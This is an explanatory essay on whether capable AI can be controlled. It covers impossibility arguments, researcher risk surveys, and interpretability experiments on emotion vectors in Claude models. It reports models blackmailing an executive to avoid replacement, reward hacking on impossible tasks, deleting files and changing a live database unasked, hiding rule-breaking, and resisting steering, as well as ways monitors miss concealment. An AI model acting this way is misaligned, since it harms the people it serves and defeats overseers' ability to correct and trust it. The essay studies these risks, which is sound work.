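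Yampolskiy makes the broader claim that none of his four senses of control can guarantee both control and safety. His argument against explicit control, where the machine follows orders literally, rests on the single order "Disobey!" The AI can obey this order only by disobeying, and if it disobeys, it has again failed to follow an order. He models this on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and on Kurt Gödel's proof that some mathematical statements are unprovable.

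The argument is valid, but it only rules out a machine that obeys every possible string of words. A household robot could respond to "Disobey!" by saying that it doesn't know what to do, and still switch off when its owner says "off", so she would lose nothing she could have wanted.

Yampolskiy argues against delegated control by criticizing a proposal from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under this proposal, the AI would carry out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Yampolskiy replies that these improved people would not be us. Their values would differ from ours, so an AI that served them would have to override us or change us. He uses symbols for present and future humanity, but his argument is a philosophical one about identity, not a proof. People often defer to what they would want if they knew more, for example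 when they take a doctor's advice, without feeling replaced.

He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises between these extremes, and illustrates the trade-off with a graph, not based on measurements, of autonomy rising and control falling as capability grows. He also allows that people could give up some capability to keep some control, and that the resulting system might be very beneficial and present only limited risk. He is therefore claiming that control is impossible to guarantee with 100% certainty.

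He thinks anything less is inadequate when the possible harm is human extinction. Arithmetic shows why he might, and also why degrees of safety still matter. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, its chance of happening within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 0.01% a year, it's about 1%. Neither arrangement is perfectly safe, but the second is far safer, and a proof that the risk can't be zero doesn't show which of them engineers could achieve.

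Yampolskiy also offers a proof that people can't predict a superintelligence. Anyone who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions herself, so she would be as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. This shows at most that she can't predict every decision. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves, but she can predict that he will win and that he will leave when the hall closes. An owner needs to make the same kind of prediction about a machine, that it will stop when she tells it to.

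Much of the remaining evidence consists of theorems from other fields. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting method can combine people's rankings while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions, and philosophers have proved similar results about comparing populations of different sizes. These theorems are obstacles to giving a machine "humanity's values", but they don't affect whether a robot stops when someone presses a button.

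A theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby states that the simplest optimal regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy argues that people can't model a superintelligence and so can't regulate one. But the theorem applies to optimal regulators, and a person can switch off a fridge at the wall without any model of how it works. They would need a model if the fridge were trying to stop them, because they would have to anticipate what it would do. Yampolskiy's argument therefore depends on the machine having some reason to resist.

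Yampolskiy also fears an infinite regress. Whatever controls a superintelligence would have to be at least as intelligent, so it would need a controller of its own. The regress doesn't start if checking work is easier than doing it, as it is with a crossword. Researchers have tested how often this is true in experiments with weaker overseers.

His analogies are easier to remember than his theorems. He quotes the observation that humans control tigers by being smarter, not stronger, which suggests that we would lose control to something smarter than us. Five years before Hinton's talk in Las Vegas, he also compared people with babies, but to argue that babies aren't in control, "despite how it might feel sometimes to the parents". In neither analogy does the less intelligent side design the smarter one or choose its goals. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, two of the optimists he quotes, consider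 the ability to do so the one key advantage that people have over a superhuman machine.

He also points to dozens of past AI failures and predicts that they will become more frequent and more serious. These failures are evidence about how often people lose control of particular systems, but they can't show that control is impossible, just as early plane crashes didn't show that flight was impossible.

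### Replies from the optimists

Yampolskiy quotes several people who disagree with him. Yudkowsky, who is very pessimistic about AI in practice, objects that "impossible" covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single working design would refute the claim. The safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence of its difficulty unless they produce a proof of impossibility. Tobias Baumann points out that designers can choose a machine's structure and goals, and that they need only one approach to work. Baumann put the chance of success at about 90%, or about 80% after allowing for other people's disagreement.

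Yampolskiy answers that the optimists have only opinions, while impossibility results support his side. He thinks people who claim the problem is solvable should have to prove it before anyone builds a superintelligence. This is a reasonable rule about what to build, since people expect an engineer to show that a bridge will stand before they drive over it, but it doesn't make the problem unsolvable. The impossibility results he cites are about perfect checkers, perfect predictions and universally acceptable values, and Baumann could accept all of them without changing his estimate.

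### Machines too complex for their designers

Gros, the physicist who thinks advanced machines will need emotions, raised another possible limit, which he calls the *complexity conundrum*. He assumes that greater intelligence requires a more complex brain or program. A mind might only be able to understand things less complex than its own architecture. Humans would then never fully understand the human brain, and a more intelligent being would never fully understand its own, more complex brain. Gros calls this a "handwaving and rather philosophical question" and offers no proof.

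Even if he is right, people could still build a machine as intelligent as themselves. He suggests trial and error, for example with evolving programs, or brute-force copying of the brain. Designers would then have a working machine but no explanation of why it works. They couldn't inspect its design for a tendency to resist shutdown, so they would have to test its behaviour and rely on external limits such as the speed-capping circuit.

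Gros argues that the conundrum would also rule out a *singularity*, a runaway process in which intelligent machines keep building more intelligent ones, because no machine would understand itself well enough to improve itself. But he also says that humans can get past this limit by trial and error. If they can, machines can too, and faster. A machine that improved itself this way might not know whether its successor would keep its goals, so a robot that cared about people could build one that didn't.

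Understanding a whole system is also different from understanding the part that matters. Probably no single person understands every component of an airliner, but teams of engineers understand its brakes very well. The conundrum would be a serious problem for control if a machine's response to a stop command were spread throughout its architecture, with no separate part that engineers could study.

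### What emotion would add

None of these arguments depends on the machine having emotions, so removing a robot's fear would not answer them. The halting proof also applies to software without emotions, such as a spreadsheet. The order "Disobey!" is paradoxical whether or not the robot is frightened, and a brain can be too complex to understand even if it has no moods.

A perfect checker for emotion is also impossible. If the second step of the two-step program sets the robot's fear to maximum instead of tipping the oil, the same proof shows that no checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever make the robot afraid.

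Under these arguments, people might be unable to predict or stop a capable machine, which matters only if it does something they want to stop. Emotion could add a motive for such behavior. A robot that feared being switched off would have a reason to resist shutdown, although so would a robot told to wash dishes, because it could not finish them while off. A robot with emotions would also need more testing. If engineers test its response to a stop command in 200 situations, and it has five moods that change how it values outcomes, they have 1,000 combinations to cover.

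On the other hand, moods might make a complex machine easier to monitor. In Gros's account of the brain, a few slow variables set the operating mode for a vast number of fast ones. An owner who couldn't follow a robot's reasoning might still be able to read its fear level and switch the robot off when the level started to rise. This would help only if the reading were accurate and the robot couldn't manipulate it.

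### How researchers rate the danger

Katja Grace has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the method. The results of the 2024 round came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the survey went to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis used 1,580 responses. When asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, respondents gave a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%.

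*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that 38% to 51% of respondents in that round, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In the 2024 survey, the figure was 51% across three wordings combined, and 26% of respondents gave at least a 25% chance.

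The wording of a survey question can shift forecasts by decades. In the survey's 2024 round, the median date for an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. The median date for an even chance of automating every occupation was 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey can't fully explain the 56-year gap. They also think the survey probably underrepresented researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

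Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's mean estimate before a public event on AI risk at Harvard was 50.5%, and attributes much of the difference to self-selection. The non-profit Palisade Research interviewed twelve current and former employees of large AI companies. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at roughly one in two, while Neel Nanda said at least 10%. Palisade acknowledges that this sample isn't representative either.

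*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks. The experts judged five more than 10% likely to be catastrophic even with practical countermeasures. The five included "dangerous capabilities", but also environmental harm and unemployment with inequality, which could happen even if every machine obeyed its owner.

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models that could evade human control were "on the horizon", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. This is compatible with his earlier doubts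 that control is impossible, because the problem could be solvable but not solved in time.

These opinions are weak evidence about whether people can control capable machines, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but International Business Times Australia also quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate it. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof.

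The surveys also ask about outcomes, which depend on much more than controllability. A researcher who thinks control is impossible but expects governments to ban superintelligence might answer 2%, while one who thinks control is quite easy but expects some company to be careless might answer 20%.

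## Experiments on emotion inside language models

Language models let researchers test whether emotion-like states affect what a machine does, because developers can record every number a model computes and change some of them while it runs. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported looking for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their paper, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), describes patterns of internal activity for 171 emotion words. Strengthening or weakening some of these patterns changed how often the model cheated, flattered or blackmailed people.

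The researchers call the result "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion. They don't claim that the model feels anything, so the experiments are about emotion-like drives and emotional display.

### How to find an emotion vector

A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers and revises that list as it passes through a stack of layers. An *emotion vector* is a direction in these numbers, in effect a recipe for which of them to raise and which to lower, that corresponds to an emotion concept such as "desperate". Sofroniew and colleagues found their vectors in four steps:

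1. Sonnet 4.5 wrote short stories in which a character experiences a given emotion. It wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 stories per emotion.
2. The researchers fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activity. They averaged over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged the results over all the stories for one emotion, then subtracted the average over all the emotions. This leaves what distinguishes desperate stories from emotional stories in general.
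4. They recorded the model's activity on unemotional text and found the main directions in which it varied. They removed those directions from the emotion vectors, because differences that show up in unemotional text probably have nothing to do with emotion.

An invented example with three emotions and three numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose the third number mostly reflects how formal a text is, so step 4 removes it.

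| | Desperate | Calm | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity | (5, 2, 4) | (1, 2, 1) | (3, 5, 4) |
| After subtracting the overall average, (3, 3, 3) | (2, −1, 1) | (−2, −1, −2) | (0, 2, 1) |
| After removing the third number | (2, −1, 0) | (−2, −1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |

To measure how desperate a new passage is, the researchers multiply its activity by the vector, number by number, and add up the results. A passage with activity (4, 1, 7) scores 8 − 1 = 7 for desperate and −8 − 1 = −9 for calm. To *steer* the model, they add or subtract a multiple of the vector from its activity while it runs and watch how its behaviour changes.

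The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user tells the model how much Tylenol they have taken for back pain, and only the dose changes between prompts. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that as the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The vectors also form a map much like the one psychologists draw of human emotions, with pleasantness as the main axis and intensity as another. Sofroniew and colleagues find this unsurprising because a much simpler program trained on word meanings might produce a similar map.

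The researchers found no lasting mood, however. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, they track the widow's emotions, and they may go back to tracking the emotion relevant to Claude's own replies when the story ends. Unlike Kismet, which had lasting drives, a language model works out the relevant emotion afresh from the text. It can still draw on earlier text, so a long record of failures can keep the "desperate" vector active.

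The vectors also carry information about what the model will do next. Their readings at the last token before Claude's reply correlated at 0.87 with the reply's emotional content, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

### Changing what the model prefers

A pattern that becomes active when a model reads about desperation need not affect what the model does, so Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors had any influence, starting with the model's preferences. They wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked the model to choose between the two in every possible pair, in both orders. They turned its 4,032 answers into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players by who beats whom. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping defraud elderly people 583.

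Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (r = 0.71), while those that activated "hostile" tended to score low (r = −0.74). The researchers then steered the model while it read half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the mean score of those activities by 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess rating scale, an activity that wins half of its comparisons would win about 77% after gaining 212 points and about 15% after losing 303. Across the 35 vectors they tried, those that correlated most strongly with preference also tended to shift it most (r = 0.85).

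An emotion vector can change what a model says it prefers, which is part of what an emotion-like drive does. An engineer might hope to make a household robot like being off by steering it with the "blissful" vector whenever it reads the word "off". But choosing an option on a questionnaire is very different from acting on that choice, and the results that matter most for control come from tests in which the model could act.

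### Blackmail and cheating

In the best-known test, the model plays Alex, an AI email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across scenarios like this one.

The "desperate" vector first became active while the model was reading other people's desperate emails. It then became active as the model wrote its own response, and spiked when the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and chose blackmail. Activation returned to normal when the model went back to sending ordinary emails.

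Steering showed that the "desperate" vector contributed to the blackmail, since adding it raised the rate. Adding "calm" lowered the rate. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that the rate was 72% when the researchers added "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and 0% when they did the reverse. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, gives the same figures but attributes 72% to adding "desperate" alone and 0% to adding "calm" alone, which is closer to Anthropic's description of the experiment.

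On either account, the same model, given the same emails and the same threat, went from never blackmailing to blackmailing in most runs. Gros's theory of emotional control predicts this problem for an owner who tests her robot only when it is calm.

Other emotions had less regular effects. Adding a moderate amount of anger increased blackmail, but adding a large amount led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. A tester who counted only blackmail would record the larger amount as an improvement, even though exposing the affair also harms the executive. Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, possibly because nervousness had been restraining the model.

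The released version of Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmails anyone in these tests, so the 22% rate does not estimate how often customers would encounter blackmail. The steered rates are even further from ordinary use, since customers' models are not steered towards desperation. They show that an internal state can have a large effect on whether a model acts against the people in charge of it, but not how often such a state occurs without steering. Some tested models have also acted against shutdown instructions, though perhaps only from confusion about which instruction took priority.

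The second test involved *reward hacking*, which means passing a test or scoring well without doing the task it was meant to measure. The researchers gave the model programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. One task was to add up a list of numbers within a very short time limit, and the model's correct program was too slow. The model then found that all the lists in the tests shared a mathematical property, and it wrote a shortcut that passed those tests but would fail on other lists. The "desperate" reading rose with each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered cheating and subsided once the cheat had passed. Here too, adding "desperate" increased the cheating, and adding "calm" reduced it.

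The researchers' steering affected what the model wrote while it cheated. When they reduced "calm", its text included outbursts in capitals and explicit questions about whether it was supposed to cheat. Adding "desperate" increased cheating by the same amount, but in some cases the written reasoning was composed and methodical. Someone reading the output would have noticed the first kind of cheating much more easily.

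### When positive emotion makes a model reckless

Within a week of the blackmail and cheating results, Anthropic published evidence against a conclusion an engineer might draw from them, that a safe robot is a calm and happy one. The evidence is in the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview.

Earlier versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions while working on code, such as deleting files nobody had asked them to delete, overwriting another programmer's work, or changing a live database when somebody had only asked a question about it. Anthropic's researchers collected records of real sessions like these from inside the company. They cut each record off just before the destructive action and had the model continue from there many times, with and without steering.

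Steering the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it less likely to stop and think, and more likely to take a destructive action. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia, or towards character traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious", had the opposite effect. Even without steering, readings for positive emotions were higher, and those for negative emotions lower, in the steps before a destructive action than at similar moments when the model paused to think.

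Anthropic called this somewhat unexpected. It suggested that negative emotion makes people ruminate and feel less able to act, so the corresponding vectors push the model to stop and think, while positive ones push it to carry on with the task. A household robot in a good mood might throw out a box of old letters because its owner asked for a tidy hall, while a slightly worried one would ask her first.

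This is hard to reconcile with "calm" reducing blackmail and cheating, unless the effect of an emotion depends on the kind of mistake the model is likely to make. The blackmailing model had plenty of time to reason, and its reasoning led it to make a threat. The model that deleted files mostly failed to reason at all, so anything that made it hesitate helped. The result for "nervous" fits this explanation, because nervousness restrained Sonnet 4.5 too. But the two sets of experiments used different models, and nobody can tell from these results alone how much of the difference comes from the models rather than the tasks.

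Mythos Preview also behaved much like Sonnet 4.5 when it got stuck. In one session, a tool it needed returned no output, and it tried 847 times to work around the problem. The reading for "frustrated" peaked early, "desperate" built up gradually, and "sorry" rose towards the end as the model wrote and rewrote its apology. In some other sessions, readings for negative emotions rose before the model cheated. Making the model more relaxed might therefore reduce cheating on impossible tasks but also lead it to delete more files when a task can be done.

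The system card also gives an example of something like guilt. Besides emotion vectors, Anthropic's researchers used *sparse autoencoders*, programs that split a model's activity into a very large number of recurring patterns, called features, without starting from a list of emotions. People then work out from examples what each feature responds to. During one training task, the model had to delete some files, but a bug left it without a tool to do so. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing became active while it planned this.

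In Arkin's simulated helicopter, the guilt counter directly controlled the weapons. A guilt feature in a language model has no such direct control over what the model may do, and in this case the model went ahead. In other cases, a similar signal did stop it. When researchers strongly amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model tended to refuse the task. In some settings, a moderate amount of such a feature made misconduct more likely and only a larger amount led to refusal, possibly because a moderate amount introduces the idea of misconduct and a larger amount also introduces disapproval of it.

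### Whether shutdown itself upsets the model

The most relevant question for an off switch is whether the thought of being shut down triggers anything like fear. Anthropic asked its models 450 questions about their own circumstances, including shutdown and the end of a conversation, and measured the emotion vectors just before each answer. In most of the models, the readings were much like those for messages from a distressed user, with more sadness and less joy than for simple factual questions. In Mythos Preview, sadness was clearly lower than it was for distressed users' messages. The readings for shutdown questions didn't stand out from those for the other topics in any of the models.

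That gives no sign of a special fear of being switched off. But the model was answering a question about shutdown rather than facing one, and the readings reflect the emotional content of the answer it is about to give. Developers also train models on how to discuss such subjects. In long interviews, Mythos Preview expressed positive feelings about its eventual replacement, but the snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 might have said the same if someone had interviewed it outside the blackmail test. Eleos AI Research, an outside group that assessed Mythos Preview, found that the model's stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted its choices.

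Anthropic also asked five models to choose between changes to their own situation and outcomes such as saving a user several hours of work. On average, the models preferred to be free of steering and similar manipulation in 87% of these choices. This matters for engineers who plan to control a robot by adjusting its emotions, since a robot that objects might resist. The objection seems to have limits. When the alternative was preventing a minor harm, such as a user receiving an insult, Mythos Preview chose the changes to its own situation only 12% of the time.

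### Concepts of emotion or emotions

Goldenberg and Gross, who study emotion in people, doubt that Sonnet 4.5 has functional emotions. They argue that emotions mainly serve to interpret a situation according to what matters to the individual and to reorganise how the individual processes everything else.

Goldenberg and Gross grant that Claude does something like interpretation, since its vectors respond to the meaning of a conversation, but they object that it does so too uniformly. In people, the same event can frighten one person, excite another and bore a third. They also cite an analysis of hundreds of brain-imaging studies in which emotions such as fear and anger did not correspond to specific brain regions, and later work in which the pattern for a single emotion varied between people and occasions. A vector that means "afraid" in every context therefore seems to them like knowledge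 of the concept of fear rather than fear itself.

The method strengthens this objection. Averaging 1,200 stories about fear always produces exactly one fear vector, however much the stories differ, so the vector's existence is no evidence that the model has one uniform fear. The steering results don't depend on uniformity, though, because a direction can change behaviour if it captures enough of what the varied cases have in common.

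Goldenberg and Gross also argue that Claude lacks the changes that follow the interpretation in a human emotion. When a person becomes afraid, attention narrows, decisions speed up, memory favours whatever seems threatening and the body prepares to act. These changes outlast the first alarm and fade when the danger has passed. Goldenberg and Gross consider them part of the emotion rather than consequences of it. Claude performs the same fixed sequence of computations for every token, however strongly its vectors are activated. They see no narrowing of attention, no faster processing and no lasting shift in how it weighs new information. On their view, the vectors affect the output in the same way as any other feature of the context.

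Goldenberg and Gross would accept that a language model has emotions if somebody showed that its emotion-like states reorganise several kinds of processing over a sustained period. They don't require a body, a face or conscious feeling. By the same standard, a crowd facing a common threat can show collective fear without having a single body, because its attention narrows and its decisions speed up for as long as the threat lasts.

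The Mythos Preview experiments partly meet this standard, though Goldenberg and Gross discuss only the work on Sonnet 4.5. Steering towards frustration or paranoia made Mythos Preview deliberate more before acting, and steering towards calm made it act sooner. Each token still took the same computation, but the model used more tokens to think before it decided. Steering therefore changed how the model reached a decision, not only what it decided. The experiments don't fully meet the standard because the researchers imposed the state from outside and looked at only one aspect of processing.

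Much of this dispute is about terminology, which matters little to an owner who wants to switch off her robot. If a direction in the robot's activity can raise the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, she has the same problem whether psychologists call it an emotion or a concept. But their objection does affect how far she can generalise. Someone who knows that a person is afraid can predict several changes that usually come together, such as narrow attention, haste and a wish to escape. If the robot's "afraid" vector doesn't produce those changes together, she has to test each effect separately, as the surprising results for calm suggest.

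### Emotions or situations

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, the Cambridge cosmologist Hiranya Peiris (2026) raises a different doubt, which matters more for control. She suggests that the model represents the structure of its situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether it can undo an action. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about desperation will partly match the model's representation of having few options left. On this view, the emotion vectors are a projection of a richer structure onto 171 axes chosen by people.

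Emotion readings can miss much of a model's activity. In the invented example, activity confined to the third number does not change the reading on any of the three emotion vectors. If a robot represented "nobody will find out" in that number, its owner would see normal emotional readings however strongly the thought influenced the robot.

Peiris cites the system card's finding that paranoia, an emotion, and perfectionism, a trait, both made Mythos Preview more careful. She finds this easier to explain if each moves the model into a situation that calls for care. The system card also describes a session in which the model had to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose as the model failed, fell when it settled for a trivial special case, and rose again when it doubted that this would work. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented a final proof that was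 wrong. Peiris thinks the vectors were tracking whether the model had a way forward, since it had achieved nothing to be satisfied about.

This last argument is weaker than it looks, because people's feelings follow what they believe, and a student who wrongly thinks she has solved a problem is still pleased. Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, a model steered towards desperation should have sounded desperate. But desperate people often hide their desperation, and an embezzler with gambling debts may keep tidy books. She then says that this steering changed the model's tone and not its behaviour. This contradicts her earlier, correct account that it increased cheating while the tone stayed composed.

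Her best evidence is that the system card gives no readings from the emotion vectors for the few cases in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then took steps to hide this. Anthropic analysed those cases with sparse autoencoders and with a tool that translates internal activity into English. The autoencoder features were about concealment, manipulation and avoiding suspicion. In one case, the translations describe strategy but no emotion during the cover-up, although they mention "escalating excitement" while the model was preparing to break the rule.

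Peiris therefore proposes reading the emotion vectors during these same cases. If they stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, then the part of the model that matters most for safety lies outside what the emotion vectors represent. If they show a recognisable pattern that rises and falls with the concealment features, the emotional account holds up. She adds that Anthropic has everything it needs to run the test and may already have the results.

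She also suggests looking for autoencoder features linked to cheating in the sessions where the model got stuck. If they become active before "desperate" rises, or at the same time, she would consider desperation a by-product of the situation, not the cause of the cheating. Another check is to measure the angle between the concealment features and the emotion vectors. Researchers express this angle as a *cosine*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. For the feature about unsafe and risky code, the most similar emotion vectors were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each with a cosine of only 0.13. Any one of them therefore captures less than 2% of the feature (0.13 squared is about 0.017), though all 171 together might capture more.

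The main test would settle the practical question better than the theoretical one. Flat readings would show that an alarm based on emotion vectors misses concealment, which is what an owner most needs to know. They wouldn't show that desperation has no influence on cheating, because a machine could cheat out of something like desperation and then hide the cheating out of unemotional calculation. Peiris says the emotional account predicts that the readings would persist through the whole case, but Sofroniew and colleagues had already found that the vectors track the current text, not a lasting state. Active readings wouldn't refute Peiris either, because on her theory situations and emotions usually occur together.

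### Repeating the experiments on open models

Outsiders can't rerun the Claude experiments because Anthropic doesn't publish the numbers that make up its models, but they can try the method on models whose numbers are public. Jeong used vectors for 20 of the 171 emotions to steer nine such models, which had between 124 million and 3 billion adjustable numbers. Emotional tone shifted in the expected direction in all nine. A separate emotion classifier agreed in 37 of 40 comparisons. In GPT-2, the smallest and oldest of the nine, doubling the amount of added calm cut the classifier's estimated probability of anger from 94.5% to 4.1%.

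Larger doses often wrecked the text. Some models repeated one word over and over, and others produced gibberish. The Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, inserted Chinese words that suited the emotion, such as a word for "invade" under added hostility. Jeong points out that a safety filter that checks only English might miss these words.

Jeong didn't find the orderly arrangement of emotions that Sofroniew and colleagues describe. The vectors for opposites such as "happy" and "sad" didn't point in opposite directions in any of the small models. Jeong suggests that small models may lack the capacity to organise emotions by pleasantness, or that their activity is clustered so closely that almost any two vectors look alike.

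A difference in method may explain some of it. Jeong subtracted the average activity for neutral text, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over all the emotions. In the invented example, leaving out the third number, subtracting the emotional average gives (2, −1) for desperate and (−2, −1) for calm, with a cosine of −0.6. If neutral text averaged (0, 1), Jeong's method would give (5, 1) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.83. These vectors are more similar because both still include whatever distinguishes emotional text from neutral text.

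Changes in tone don't show that steering affects misconduct, and Jeong didn't test blackmail or cheating. *Gemotions*, an informal replication posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tested the blackmail scenario on Google's open model Gemma4-31B. The model blackmailed in 86% of runs without steering, 82% with calm added, 89% with desperation added and 91% with calm subtracted.

All three changes go in the direction that the Claude results predict, but they are tiny compared with a change from 0% to 72%. If each rate came from 100 runs, chance alone could easily produce differences of three or four points. The high starting rate leaves little room for an increase but plenty for a decrease, yet added calm barely reduced it. Stronger steering might have had a larger effect. So far, there is evidence from many models that emotion vectors can change a model's tone, but only Anthropic's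 work provides evidence that they can strongly change whether it acts against people.

### Emotion readings as a means of control

Anthropic proposes three uses for its findings, of which monitoring is the most developed. A developer could watch for spikes in vectors such as "desperate" or "panicked" and check the model's work more closely when they occur. Because one emotion can arise in many situations, this might catch misconduct that nobody had thought to list. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, from Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford University, similarly describes the experiments as support for a kind of "psychiatric monitoring".

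Anthropic ran a related system while training Mythos Preview, using autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. The system flagged sessions in which a feature's peak activity was in roughly the top 1%. Software then discarded groups of sessions in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest, which included real misconduct.

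The sorting is necessary because an active vector doesn't show whose emotion it represents. The "desperate" vector became active in the blackmail test while the model was still reading other people's emails, and a household robot reading a thriller aloud might set off the same alarm. False alarms are also common when misconduct is rare. Suppose a monitor flags 10,000 of a million sessions, including 80 of the 100 that involve serious misconduct. More than 99% of its flags are then false. That is acceptable if a flag leads to a second look, but not if it switches off the robot.

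Missed cases are the more serious problem. A monitor that looked only for negative emotions would have missed the destructive actions of Mythos Preview, which tended to follow positive ones. A monitor that switched the model off whenever frustration rose might even have interrupted it just as it was becoming more careful. If Peiris is right, monitoring emotions could also miss deliberate concealment. Monitoring with autoencoder features covers more than emotions, but recognising misconduct doesn't by itself prevent it. In the system card for the later Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions, and that its internal activity indicates awareness that they are transgressive.

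Anthropic's second proposal is to avoid training models to hide emotion. If a company penalises its robot for saying that it is frustrated, the robot may learn to be less frustrated or may only learn not to say so. The company would see the same polite robot either way. Anthropic worries that learning to hide frustration would be a form of deception that could spread to other subjects.

When desperation was added, the model cheated while its writing stayed composed, which shows that an internal state can already affect behaviour without appearing in the text. Expressed emotion was also a poor guide to internal state in Mythos Preview. A second model rated the emotion in Mythos Preview's answers about its own circumstances, and the ratings correlated with the internal readings at only 0.18 to 0.46, depending on the emotion. Even at 0.46, expression accounts for only about a fifth of the variation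 in the readings. Training models not to express emotion could weaken the correlation further.

The same reasoning applies to the monitor. If training penalised high "desperate" readings directly, the model might learn to represent the same situation in a way the vector doesn't detect. Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that its monitoring revealed, but never trained directly on the features' activity. That restraint rules out the simplest way to train a desperate model to be calm.

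The third proposal is to choose pretraining data with more examples of people who stay resilient under pressure and show empathy without losing their composure. This makes sense if emotion vectors come mostly from pretraining, as Anthropic found for Sonnet 4.5. In Mythos Preview, too, most emotion readings were similar before and after post-training. The data would still need to include desperate characters, because a model has to understand desperation to help a user who has just received an eviction notice. The aim would be to change what tends to follow desperation, so that more characters who run out of options ask for help and fewer commit crimes.

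Anthropic presents this as a subject for future work, not as something it has tested. Its data on Mythos Preview also suggest that better novels in the pretraining data won't help much if a later stage of training rewards cheating. Cheating and overeager behaviour grew during post-training, and in some cases the company traced bad behaviour to training examples that had rewarded almost exactly that behaviour.

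A more modest remedy is to give the model an honest way out of tasks it can't complete. The "desperate" vector rose when Claude faced tasks that nobody could complete honestly, or tools that didn't work. Anthropic sometimes used signs of negative emotion during training to find badly framed tasks and fix them. An honest way out should help whether the model cheats because of desperation, which it should reduce, or because it has no other option. A household robot that can tell its owner, without penalty, that it couldn't remove a stain has less reason to hide the shirt.

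## Experiments with overseers weaker than the system they judge

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides ways of controlling an advanced AI into two groups. *Capability control* limits what the system can do, and *motivation selection* shapes its goals. A box that cuts a machine off from the outside world is capability control, as is a circuit that caps the speed of a robot's arm. EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* lists direct specification as one form of motivation selection, in which designers write down the system's goals or rules, as Asimov did with his Three Laws.

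Bostrom recommends capability control only as a supplement, because a more intelligent machine is better at finding flaws in the limits placed on it. A household robot that can't open the front door might persuade a visitor to open it. Bostrom also thinks people need to have their control methods in place before a machine becomes superintelligent. John Danaher explains for IEET, an ethics think tank, that such a machine might have such an advantage over people that nobody could constrain it.

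Developers shape a language model's goals mostly by training it, and somebody has to judge the results. Suppose a robot prepares its owner's tax return and she can't tell a correct return from one that only looks thorough. If she rewards the returns she likes, she trains the robot to produce returns that look thorough. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that people, or weaker AI systems, can use to judge the work of a more capable system. These methods rely on work being easier to check than to do.

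### How the methods work

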